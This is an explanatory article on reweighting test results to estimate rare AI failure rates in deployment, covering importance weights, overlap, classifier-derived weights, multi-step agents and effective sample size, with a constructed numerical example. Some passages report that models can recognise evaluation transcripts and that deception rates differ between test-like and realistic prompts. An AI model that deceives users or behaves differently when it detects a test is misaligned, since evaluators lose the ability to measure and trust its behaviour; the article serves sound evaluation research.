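# Unstable weights and missing contexts when reweighting rare AI failure rates

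## What reweighting a failure rate means and what it needs

Reweighting is a statistical method for estimating how common something is in one population from a sample of a different one. Pollsters whose respondents are older than the electorate, for example, count each young respondent as more than one person and each old respondent as less than one. Evaluators of AI systems can reweight test results in the same way to estimate how often a system will misbehave in use, where the mix of situations differs from the mix in the tests.

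A *context* is the situation in which a model acts: the conversation so far, the task and the tools available. *Deployment traffic* is the population of contexts that arise in real use, and the *evaluation set* is the contexts on which evaluators tested the model. The *failure rate* is the share of contexts in which a specified bad behaviour occurs, such as deceiving a user about having run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI create such contexts by cutting real conversations off after a user's message. They then have an unreleased model write the next reply, and report misbehaviour rates per 100,000 replies.

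That unit suits rare failures. Even a rate of 20 per 100,000 would produce 2,000 failures a day in a service that handles ten million requests a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about scale and adds that plain sampling is a very inefficient way to measure such rates. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) gives a rule of thumb that the number of tests needed for a relative error of about 10 percent is roughly 100 divided by the rate, which is 500,000 tests for a rate of 20 per 100,000.

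Test prompts seldom come in the same mix as real use, partly by design. According to Williams and colleagues, evaluators in industry favour difficult, severe or adversarial prompts. Such prompts are good for stress-testing a model but are little help in estimating how often it fails in ordinary work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a standard measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts' similarity was 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the users' queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may well be closer to what real attackers type.

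Coding tests also differ from real use in how much detail the requests contain. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of curated bug reports and feature requests. Of the real requests, 88 percent contained little more than a problem statement, compared with 7 percent of the benchmark problems. When the researchers rewrote 381 of the benchmark problems in the sparse, casual style of real users, the average solve rate across seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points.

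*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto US occupations. The tasks cluster around programming, while most human work and pay are in other fields. But employment is only a rough proxy for AI traffic. Real use of agents also leans towards programming, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on usage data from Anthropic.

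### The weight and the two estimates

Write p(x) for the probability of context x in deployment traffic and q(x) for its probability in the evaluation set. The *importance weight* of the context is the ratio of the two:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A context that is twice as common in use as in the tests has a weight of 2, and one that is half as common has a weight of 0.5. With the shares that Kim and colleagues measured, each sparse coding problem in the benchmark would get a weight of 88/7, about 12.6, and each detailed one a weight of 12/93, about 0.13. (The letters vary between papers, and some authors write q for deployment and p for the tests.)

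Let f(x) be the probability that the system fails in context x. The deployment failure rate is the average of f over deployment traffic, which is the sum of p(x)f(x). Suppose an evaluator draws contexts from q instead and multiplies each result by its weight. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)f(x)] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

$$= \sum_x p(x)f(x)$$

The q(x) cancels, leaving the deployment failure rate. The same argument holds outside AI. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies such weights to benchmark scores and cites a 2007 paper by Sugiyama and colleagues for this correction. It also mentions a related method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely to be sampled than others.

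In practice the evaluator has n tests. Let y be 1 for a test that failed and 0 for one that passed. The *plain* estimate divides the weighted failures by the number of tests:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i$$

The *self-normalised* estimate divides them by the sum of the weights:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i y_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

If the tests cover all of deployment traffic, the weights average 1 over many tests and the two estimates are close. The plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation would equal the true rate, but it requires weights on the correct absolute scale. The self-normalised estimate needs only relative weights, because any constant that multiplies all of them cancels between the numerator and denominator. An evaluator can therefore use it knowing only how common each kind of request is compared with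 the others.

The self-normalised estimate is biased. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, describes the bias as typically negligible once the sample is large. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, caution that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n but can be far from negligible in small and medium-sized samples. Neither the self-normalised estimate nor the ordinary one always has the smaller variance. Zhang and colleagues chose the self-normalised form for their deployment-weighted benchmark scores.

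### The two conditions

Test results alone do not limit how high a deployment failure rate can be. Kaur argues this by supposing that all failures occur in contexts that the tests almost never sample but that make up nearly all deployment traffic. The tests could then find no failures even though the deployed system fails constantly. To rule out such cases, an evaluator has to assume some link between the tests and deployment. Reweighting relies on two such assumptions.

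The first requirement is that, within each context, the system fails at the same rate in testing and in use. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when only the mix of contexts changes, and *concept* or *mechanism shift* when outcomes change within the same context. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, makes this distinction. Reweighting corrects only covariate shift because, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, it changes how much each group counts but keeps the outcomes observed within each group in the original sample. If a model deceives users half as often in tests as in real conversations of the same kind, the weighted estimate will be half the true rate, even with perfect weights.

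For AI systems, the test environment can break this condition. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment, so the mix of contexts matched deployment by design. Some failure rates still differed from those in real traffic because the sampling set-up and the tools did not behave as they do in production. For the behaviours that the team forecast worst, this mismatch caused more error than the change in conversations between one model's deployment and the next.

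Models may also behave differently because they can recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and had it judge whether each came from an evaluation, it flagged at least 98.9 percent of those from every traditional test suite they tried and 5.4 percent of those from real traffic. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. Xiong, Bhargava and Hong (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*. When they rewrote test-like prompts to resemble real use, deception fell by about 25 percent and refusals rose by about 13 percent. The test versions would therefore have overstated deception in those models, but the error could run in the opposite direction for other models or behaviours.

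The second condition is *positivity*, which many authors call overlap. Every context in deployment traffic must be one that could also have appeared in the evaluation set, so q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x) is. Owen points out that the plain estimate needs slightly less, since q(x) may be zero in contexts where the system never fails. This exception is little help to an evaluator, who would have to know before testing which contexts the system never fails in. The self-normalised estimate needs full positivity anyway, because its denominator has to represent all of the traffic.

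Social scientists need the same two conditions when they generalize an experiment's result to a wider population. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, considers failures of the second potentially more harmful. One of Huang's examples is a cash-grant programme in northern Uganda, where every participant had completed a grant application. A researcher estimating how the grants would affect everyone in the region might worry that applicants are unusually motivated. Measuring motivation would not solve this, because the experiment includes no unmotivated people whose results could be given more weight.

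### Thin overlap and absent support

The *support* of a distribution is the set of contexts that it can produce. Support is *absent* when the evaluation set cannot produce some deployment contexts. For those contexts q(x) is zero, so the weight p(x)/q(x) is undefined. *Thin overlap* is the milder problem in which positivity holds but some deployment contexts are so rare among the tests that their weights are very large. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in a survey ranging from chemistry to climate science, and they reserve "thin" for weights with no upper limit. In a table with a handful of groups, every weight that exists is finite, so thinness there is a matter of degree.

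When overlap is thin, further tests from the same source will bring in more of the scarce contexts, and the estimate will slowly settle. Until then, a few results strongly influence the estimate. Evaluators often gauge this influence with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted tests that would give about the same precision. When support is absent, further tests from the same source add no information about the missing contexts, however many are run. *Beyond survivorship bias* similarly says that near-zero probability can make an estimate unstable, while zero probability rules out recovery from the observed data unless the analyst adds outside assumptions.

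An evaluator cannot tell from a count of zero whether the test procedure rarely produces a context or never can. A context with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the test procedure will be missing from 100,000 random tests about 37 percent of the time, and another batch may well contain it. To establish absent support, the evaluator has to look at how the tests were produced. For example, the main sample of ChatGPT conversations used by Williams and colleagues left out enterprise customers, traffic through OpenAI's programming interface, and every conversation with a file attached. Drawing more conversations under those filters could not show how a model handles an attachment, so the team describes its rates as most representative of the filtered slice.

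Both problems are worse for agents that act over many steps. If a context includes everything an agent has done so far, its weight is the product of the weights of the individual steps, as Chen and colleagues explain. If the tests could never have produced one of those steps, the whole run has no weight. Small differences between weights also compound. The scatter of a weighted estimate depends on the average squared weight. If that average is 1.1 for a single step and the steps are independent, it reaches about 117 after 50 steps.

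### A worked example

The table below is a made-up example. It divides deployment traffic into five *strata*, groups of contexts that the evaluator treats as alike for weighting. Most of the 100,000 tests in the evaluation set are short chats, because those are cheap to run.

| Stratum (constructed data) | Tests | Share of tests (q) | Share of traffic (p) | Weight (p/q) | Failures | Weighted failures |
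|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short chat | 60,000 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| B: coding help | 30,000 | 30% | 30% | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| C: long documents | 9,500 | 9.5% | 19% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| D: supervised agents with tools | 500 | 0.5% | 15% | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| E: unattended agents | 0 | 0% | 6% | none | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | | 20 | 47 (A to D) |

Strata D and E differ in whether a person approves the agent's actions. This difference also occurs in practice. In Anthropic data that The Decoder describes, new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Stratum D has thin overlap with the tests. Stratum E has absent support because the evaluator ran no tests on unattended agents.

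The raw failure rate counts every test equally. With 20 failures in 100,000 tests it is 20 per 100,000.

The plain weighted estimate multiplies each failure by the weight of its stratum. The sum is 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 30 = 47, and dividing by 100,000 tests gives 47 per 100,000. This is how much strata A to D contribute to the failure rate of the whole deployment. Unattended agents add more, by an amount that these tests can at best bound.

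For the self-normalised estimate, the evaluator adds up the weights of all the tests, including those that passed. The weights are 30,000 for A, 30,000 for B, 19,000 for C and 15,000 for D, which total 94,000. Dividing 47 by 94,000 gives 50 per 100,000, the failure rate within the 94 percent of traffic that the tests cover. Anyone who quotes it as the rate for the whole system assumes that unattended agents fail as often as the rest of the traffic does on average.

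Reweighting therefore raises the estimate from 20 to 47 per 100,000, even before considering unattended agents. The single failure in stratum D's 500 tests accounts for 30 of the 47.

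## Choosing the context variables and estimating the weights

The worked example took its strata and traffic shares as given. In practice, an evaluator has to choose which features of a context to record, measure them in both the tests and the deployment traffic, and turn the measurements into weights. Choosing the features causes the most trouble. If the evaluator omits a feature that affects failure, the system may fail at different rates in tests and in deployment within what looks like one context. Recording too many features may leave the tests and the traffic with almost no contexts in common.

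### Which variables to record

A variable matters for reweighting only if it affects failure and its distribution differs between the tests and deployment. Document length, for example, would need no correction if long documents were equally common in both, or if the system handled them as safely as short ones. Egami and Hartman (2019), in *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results*, call a sufficient collection of such variables a *separating set*. Their definition concerns experiments on people, but it also applies to AI tests. Once the evaluator knows these variables for a context, knowing whether it came from a test or from deployment should not improve the prediction of failure.

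Their data came from the Ugandan cash-grant programme that Huang also used. The experiment recorded about 40 background variables, but the survey of the wider population included only eight of them, such as age, schooling and household size. The researchers who ran the experiment could therefore adjust only for those eight. An AI evaluator has the same problem when the prompts in a test suite have difficulty labels and those in the deployment logs don't. But the evaluator can go back and label the text in both samples by the same procedure, which isn't possible with a finished survey.

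Labelling errors distort the weights most in strata with few tests. Suppose a labeller misfiles 1 percent of short chats under supervised agents in both samples. In the worked example, this adds 600 misfiled chats to the 500 real tests in stratum D, while D's share of traffic rises only from 15 to 15.3 percent. D's weight falls from 30 to about 14, so the one failure found there gets less than half the weight it should.

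Traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within a deployment than between consecutive deployments. They suggest that the most recent traffic may be the best guide, but caution that system prompt updates during a deployment confound the comparison.

### Weights from stratum shares

With only a few strata, counting is enough. Suppose the evaluator has n tests, of which n_s fall in stratum s, and a sample of m deployment contexts, of which m_s fall in the same stratum. The estimated weight is the ratio of the two shares:

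$$\hat{w}_s = \frac{m_s/m}{n_s/n}$$

*Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2022) analyses this method for medical trials. In its introductory example, 75 percent of trial participants carry a genetic mutation, compared with 30 percent of the patients doctors want to treat. Each carrier gets a weight of 30/75, or 0.4, and each non-carrier gets 70/25, or 2.8.

If k_s tests in the stratum failed, putting these weights into the plain estimate gives

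$$\hat{R} = \sum_s \frac{m_s}{m}\cdot\frac{k_s}{n_s}$$

The weighted estimate is therefore the average of the strata's failure rates, weighted by each stratum's share of traffic. Stratum D's rate is 1 in 500, or 200 per 100,000. Multiplying that by D's 15 percent share gives the 30 per 100,000 that D contributed to the total.

The formula gives a biased estimate when there are few tests. If no test falls in a stratum, that stratum drops out of the sum, as though the system never failed there. Colnet and colleagues show that this bias shrinks exponentially as the number of tests grows. A stratum with 0.5 percent of the test probability will be missing from 100 random tests about 61 percent of the time, but from 1,000 tests less than 1 percent of the time.

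The deployment sample also adds error. With 1,000 labelled deployment contexts, the standard error of D's 15 percent share is about 1.1 percentage points, which shifts D's weight by a little over 2 in either direction. Colnet and colleagues show that when the target sample is small, adding more trial participants eventually stops improving the estimate. Evaluations of rare failures are usually far from this limit, because an error of 2 in a weight of 30 is small compared with the error in a failure rate estimated from a single failure.

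### Weights from a classifier

Counting breaks down when the description has many variables, because most combinations of values occur once or never. A common alternative is to pool the two samples and train a classifier to tell deployment contexts from test contexts. Let c(x) be the probability that a pooled context with description x came from deployment. The pool contains deployment contexts of this kind in proportion to m × p(x) and tests of this kind in proportion to n × q(x), so the odds are

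$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{m\,p(x)}{n\,q(x)}$$

Solving for the ratio p(x)/q(x) gives the weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) derives such a ratio from Bayes' rule and estimates it with logistic regression. The factor n/m corrects for unequal sample sizes. Suppose the evaluator pools the 100,000 tests of the worked example with 20,000 deployment contexts. About 3,000 of the deployment contexts would be supervised agents, compared with 500 of the tests, so c is 3,000/3,500, or 0.857. The odds, c/(1 − c), are 6, and multiplying them by 100,000/20,000 gives the correct weight of 30. Without the factor, every weight and the plain estimate would be a fifth of their correct values. The self-normalised estimate would not change, because the factor cancels.

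The weight is unstable when c is close to 1. The table shows how an error of 0.009 in the classifier's probability changes the weight when the samples are the same size.

| True probability c | True weight | Estimated probability | Estimated weight | Estimated ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 10.1 |
| 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.509 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.900 | 9.0 | 0.909 | 10.0 | 1.11 |
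| 0.980 | 49 | 0.989 | 90 | 1.83 |
| 0.990 | 99 | 0.999 | 999 | 10.1 |

A tenfold error in a weight does little harm when the classifier's predicted probability is near 0, because the test counts for almost nothing either way, but near 1 it affects the tests that count most. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) reports severe instability of this kind even in an example with a single variable, where the classifier's weights followed the general trend of the true ratios but scattered widely around it.

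The classifier therefore has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 99 percent of the contexts it gives a probability of 0.99 should come from deployment. A classifier can separate two sources very well without being calibrated, and Chen and colleagues call for a separate calibration check before using its scores as ratios. Weighting a context with a classifier trained on it is also risky. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026) avoid this in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* by *cross-fitting*. They split the data into parts and compute the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the others.

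Shi and colleagues also combine the weights with a model that predicts the outcome from the context. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the predictions, so it disappears if either is exactly right. This is of limited help when failures are rare, because 20 failures are very few for training a prediction model.

Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, prove that weights built from estimated distributions can recover an average to within an error ε, provided that nearly all of the traffic has a ratio below B/4. The number of tests in their guarantee grows as (B/ε)². In the worked example, B would have to be at least 120, so for an error of 10 per 100,000 the formula gives more than a trillion tests, before constant factors. The guarantee covers any bounded function, so it greatly overstates the number of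 tests needed for one that is nearly always zero. Still, a guarantee of this type does not establish that a weighted rare-failure rate from 100,000 tests is accurate.

### Finer descriptions leave fewer contexts in common

An evaluator who doubts that the coding tests in stratum B resemble real coding requests can split the stratum further by features such as programming language, request length and whether the request includes an error message. Each split makes it more plausible that the AI fails equally often on tests and real requests in the same cell. But ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 cells, and twenty make more than a million, over ten for every test in the worked example.

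More tests would fill some of the empty cells, but D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that part of the problem would remain even with unlimited data. They write about studies that compare treated with untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to deployment contexts and tests. They start from *strict overlap*, which requires c(x) to lie between some small number η and 1 − η for every context. With samples of equal size and η = 0.01, every weight must lie between 1/99 and 99.

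This looks like a mild condition on individual contexts, yet it limits how much the two populations can differ as a whole. For d variables and equally large samples, the theorem implies that

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left|\mu_k^{\text{dep}}-\mu_k^{\text{eval}}\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{d}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}$$

The left side is the gap between a variable's deployment mean and its evaluation mean, averaged over the variables. On the right, λ is the largest variance of the variables along any single direction, taken from whichever population has the smaller value. If the variables are independent and each has a variance of 1, then λ is 1, and for η = 0.01 the square root is about 9.8/√d. The average gap can then be at most 3.1 standard deviations with 10 variables, 0.31 with 1,000, and 0.1 with 10,000. If the average gap between the tests and deployment is larger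 than that, the weights must break their limit.

When variables are independent, their separate weights multiply, so the logarithms add. A cap of 99 on the combined weight limits its logarithm to about 4.6, however many variables there are. If each variable raises the average log weight in deployment by 0.05, the average reaches that limit with about 90 variables.

The result matters for prompts because evaluators often represent text by an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from it. The limit of 0.31 standard deviations would apply to an embedding with 1,000 independent coordinates. Real coordinates are correlated, which loosens the limit, so it depends more on the number of independent directions in the data than on the length of the list. If all the variance lay evenly in 50 directions, the limit would be about 1.4 standard deviations.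 *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text as a control variable, listed the theorem's implications for text as an open problem.

Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, have since demonstrated the effect in a simulation. A single hidden variable determined which group each case was likely to join, and the two groups overlapped well on it. The analyst saw only a large number of sparse, text-like stand-ins for that variable. The estimated probabilities of group membership moved towards 0 and 1, often beyond the cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.97, and a larger share fell beyond them as the researchers added stand-ins. Since the groups overlapped on the hidden variable, the apparent lack of overlap came from the stand-ins used to describe the cases.

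Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 pick out test transcripts, and their results give a sense of how large the weights can be in AI evaluations. If an evaluator used the model's classification as the only context variable, the few tests it misclassified as real traffic would need an average weight of at least 86 to represent most of deployment. If the model recognised every transcript in a suite as a test, no such weight would exist. The model read whole transcripts and relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file named solution.py. A system that recognises tests by such cues may also behave differently because of them, which is one reason not to ignore them.

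### What coarser strata assume

Merging strata produces larger cells and smaller or more stable weights, but it can also completely hide a gap in testing. In the worked example, stratum E (unattended agents) has no tests and therefore no weight. Suppose the evaluator merges it with stratum D (supervised agents) into one stratum called "agents with tools". The new stratum has 500 tests, one failure and 21 percent of traffic, so its weight is 21/0.5, or 42. The overall estimate becomes 5 + 6 + 6 + 42 = 59 per 100,000. The weights now add up to exactly 100,000, and nothing in the table shows that unattended agents went untested.

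The extra 12 per 100,000 comes entirely from the assumption, made by merging the two contexts, that unattended agents fail at the supervised agents' rate of 200 per 100,000. Unattended agents make up 6 percent of traffic, so they contribute 12. If removing human approval made failures ten times as common, they would contribute 120 and the total would be 167. The 500 tests cannot distinguish between these cases, and without the assumption we can only put bounds on the total.

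A classifier can also merge contexts without anyone choosing to. If its inputs record tool use but not whether a person approves each action, it cannot distinguish D from E, and it gives the supervised tests the weight of both. Leaving the variable out does not close the gap, because Huang defines an overlap violation by the variables that change the outcome, whether or not anyone measured them.

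Merging can bias the estimate even when every stratum has tests. Suppose the evaluator merges long documents (C) with supervised agents (D). The combined stratum has 10,000 tests, 4 failures and 34 percent of traffic, so its weight is 3.4 and it contributes 13.6 per 100,000. Separately, C and D contributed 36, so merging them lowers the overall estimate from 47 to about 25. This happens because agents make up 44 percent of the merged traffic but only 5 percent of the merged tests. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the more general point that equal outcome rates within fine categories do not guarantee equal rates within simplified ones.

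The exception is a variable that has no bearing on failure, which an evaluator can drop without adding bias. Suppose half of real requests open with a greeting, none of the tests do, and the greeting doesn't change how the system behaves. Half of the traffic then lacks support only because the context description includes greetings, so the evaluator can restore support by leaving them out.

Weighting on an irrelevant variable can reduce precision even where overlap holds. Colnet and colleagues show that if the variable is independent of the others, including it multiplies the variance in large samples by the sum of p²/q over its values, where p is a value's share in deployment and q is its share in the tests. If half of deployment conversations but only 5 percent of the tests opened with a greeting, the sum would be 0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.95, or about 5.3. The evaluator would need more than five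 times as many tests to regain the lost precision.

Some methods try to find the relevant part of a text automatically. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) learns a representation that keeps the information needed for the adjustment and discards enough of the rest to restore overlap. Zhang and Cai select a small set of words instead. Their statistical check can show that the selection has lost something important, but a selection that passes may still be incomplete.

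An evaluator can also replace the description with a single *prognostic score* that captures everything in it that bears on the outcome. D'Amour and colleagues point out that overlap is then necessary only in the score, which is often a weaker requirement. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) provides evidence that prompts carry such information. Of 4,923 prompts that produced no failure in five attempts with Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 failed when the researchers sampled them more times. Scores based on embeddings and text features helped rank the prompts by how likely they were to fail. The study uses these scores to set priorities, not as calibrated failure probabilities, which an evaluator would want before building strata on them.

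The existing tests include no cases of agents running unattended, so no score learned from those tests can show what happens in such cases. Even for variables that do appear in the tests, it is hard to establish that a variable is irrelevant when failures are rare. If a feature is present in half of the tests and doubles the failure rate, a standard significance test at the 5 percent level would miss the effect about 70 percent of the time with 20 failures in total. Seeing no difference among 20 failures is therefore weak support for dropping a variable, and the decision has to rest mainly on knowledge of how the system works.

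### Agents that act over many steps

Because an agent's weights multiply over the steps of a run, their spread depends on how much testing and deployment differ at each step. The *chi-squared divergence* measures that difference. It equals the average squared weight, taken over the tests, minus 1. If an agent in the tests chooses one of two actions half of the time and an agent in deployment chooses it about 66 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.1. Chen and colleagues give the result for T steps:

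$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[w_T^2\right] = \left(1+\chi^2\right)^T$$

The formula assumes that the step weights are independent and follow the same distribution under the test procedure. At 0.1 per step, the average squared weight is 2.6 after 10 steps, 117 after 50 and nearly 13,800 after 100. Dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight gives roughly the effective sample size, so 100,000 runs of 50 steps are equivalent to about 850 ordinary runs. At a failure rate of 50 per 100,000, 850 ordinary runs would contain 0.4 failures on average.

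The steps of a real agent's run are not independent, since an early decision affects later ones. Chen and colleagues note that when each step depends only on the one before, growth is still exponential under suitable conditions, but the rate depends on how the steps are linked. Errors in estimated weights also compound. If a classifier overstates every step's weight by 2 percent, the estimated weight of a 50-step run is 2.7 times its true value.

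The best way to keep the weights stable is to have fewer steps that differ between evaluation and deployment. If the evaluator runs the same model with the same tools and the same kind of user as in deployment, every later step has a weight of 1, and only the starting tasks need reweighting. The weight of 30 for supervised agents in the worked example comes from the starting tasks alone. Reusing logged runs of an older model is much harder, because the two models may differ at every step.

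Williams and colleagues avoid the product by testing only the next reply in a real conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. The method may still miss how a new model and its users adapt to each other over a conversation.

Another approach weights individual situations by how often they occur across all steps, ignoring the path that led to them. Chen and colleagues explain that this removes the dependence on the length of the run if the process settles into a stable pattern, but loses information about whole runs. The method can estimate the share of an agent's steps that go wrong, but not, by itself, the share of runs in which the agent ever deletes a user's files, because the same number of bad steps could be spread over many runs or concentrated in a few.

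## How uneven weights shrink the evidence from rare failures

In the worked example, a single failure among the supervised agents accounts for 30 of the 47 weighted failures. If the 500 tests in that stratum had produced no failures, the estimate would have been 17 per 100,000. With two failures, it would have been 77. Such swings can occur even when the weights are correct, because a large weight magnifies the effect of chance in a small group of tests.

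### The variance of a weighted failure rate

The plain estimate is an average of n terms, each equal to the weight w for a test that failed and to 0 for a test that passed. If the tests are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of one term divided by n. The variance of one term is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Squaring y changes nothing, because y is always 0 or 1, so the mean square is the expected value of w²f. The mean is the failure rate R. Therefore

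$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[w(x)^2 f(x)\right]-R^2\right)$$

When failures are rare, the R² hardly matters. It can never exceed the first term multiplied by the share of tests that fail. In the worked example the first term is about 0.0092 and R² is about 0.0000002. Dropping it leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[w(x)^2 f(x)\right]$$

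Contexts in which the system never fails contribute nothing to this expression, however large their weights. A large weight shrinks the evidence only where failures occur, and it enters the expression squared.

The variance also has a simple interpretation in terms of deployment. Since w is p/q, averaging w²f over the tests gives the same result as averaging wf over deployment traffic, an identity that Owen lists among the useful facts about weights. The average of wf over deployment is R times the average weight of a deployment failure. Dividing the variance by R² then gives the relative variance:

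$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)}{R^2}\approx\frac{\text{average weight of a deployment failure}}{nR}$$

When tests are drawn directly from deployment traffic, every weight is 1 and the relative variance is 1/(nR), where nR is the expected number of failures. Reweighting therefore multiplies the relative variance by the average weight of a deployment failure.

An evaluator can estimate all of this from the test results by adding up squared weights:

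| Stratum (constructed data) | Weight | Tests | Squared weights, all tests | Failures | Weighted failures | Squared weights, failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short chat | 0.5 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B: coding help | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: long documents | 2 | 9,500 | 38,000 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| D: supervised agents | 30 | 500 | 450,000 | 1 | 30 | 900 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 533,000 | 20 | 47 | 920.5 |

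The standard error is √920.5, or about 30, per 100,000, which is 65 percent of the estimate of 47 per 100,000. The raw failure rate of 20 per 100,000 has a relative standard error of only 22 percent, but it is for the wrong mix of contexts. The one failure in stratum D accounts for 98 percent of the variance, and the ten in stratum A account for 0.3 percent, so running more short chats would barely improve the estimate's precision.

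The average weight of a deployment failure is 920.5/47, or about 19.6. If the evaluator had drawn 100,000 contexts from deployment traffic, in the proportions of the same four strata, the relative standard error would have been about 15 percent.

### The usual effective sample size

Evaluators more often summarise uneven weights with the effective sample size. The simplest derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers and supposes that every outcome has the same variance σ², whatever its weight. The variance of the weighted average is then

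$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

An ordinary average of m results has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is n when all n tests have equal weight, and 1 when one test holds all the weight. In the worked example it is 94,000² divided by 533,000, or about 16,600, which is about one sixth of the number of tests in the evaluation.

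The formula came into use in two fields. In survey sampling it goes back to Leslie Kish, whose 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* introduced the term *design effect* for the factor by which a survey's design multiplies the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. When the weights are unrelated to people's answers, the design effect of weighting is n divided by the effective sample size, which is about 6 in the worked example.

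The other field is *importance sampling*, the simulation technique of drawing from one distribution and reweighting to another. Elvira and colleagues trace the formula in this field to a 1992 technical report by Kong, and estimate that thousands of publications have used it since. Kong defined the effective sample size as n times the variance of an estimate from n direct draws, divided by the variance of the self-normalised estimate from n weighted draws. Usually neither variance can be computed, so Kong approximated the effective sample size by n/(1 + Var(w)), for weights that average 1. Kong's report does not include the last step, from this approximation to the formula above. The only account of that step that Elvira and colleagues could find from before their own paper was a 2010 blog post by one of them.

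### What the formula leaves out

The evaluation is worth fewer than the roughly 8 failures suggested by an effective sample size of 16,600 and a failure rate of 50 per 100,000 in the covered traffic. That estimate is too high because Kong's approximation drops a term.

Write μ for the failure rate in the covered traffic, and scale the weights to average 1. In large samples, n times the variance of the self-normalised estimate is the deployment average of w(y − μ)². An average of a product splits into two parts:

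$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[w\,(y-\mu)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_p[w]\,\mu(1-\mu)+\operatorname{Cov}_p\!\left(w,(y-\mu)^2\right)$$

The usual formula keeps the first part and drops the second, which is the covariance between the weights and the squared deviations of the outcomes. Dropping it is correct only if the weights and squared deviations are uncorrelated. When failures are rare, (y − μ)² is nearly 1 for a failure and nearly 0 otherwise, so the covariance is positive whenever deployment failures have larger weights than other traffic. In the worked example, the average weight is 19.6 among deployment failures and 5.7 across all covered traffic, so the dropped part is about two and a half times as large as the first. Including it reduces the effective sample size from 16,600 to about 4,800.

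Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that the dropped term is not guaranteed to be small. They saw it as an advantage that the formula does not involve the quantity being estimated. Elvira and colleagues regard this as a sign that the approximation must be loose, because one set of weighted draws can give an accurate estimate of one quantity and a disastrous estimate of another. Owen raises the same problem in his 2018 lectures, in a footnote to the word "fixed", where he notes that the outcomes and the weights are linked because both depend on the context.

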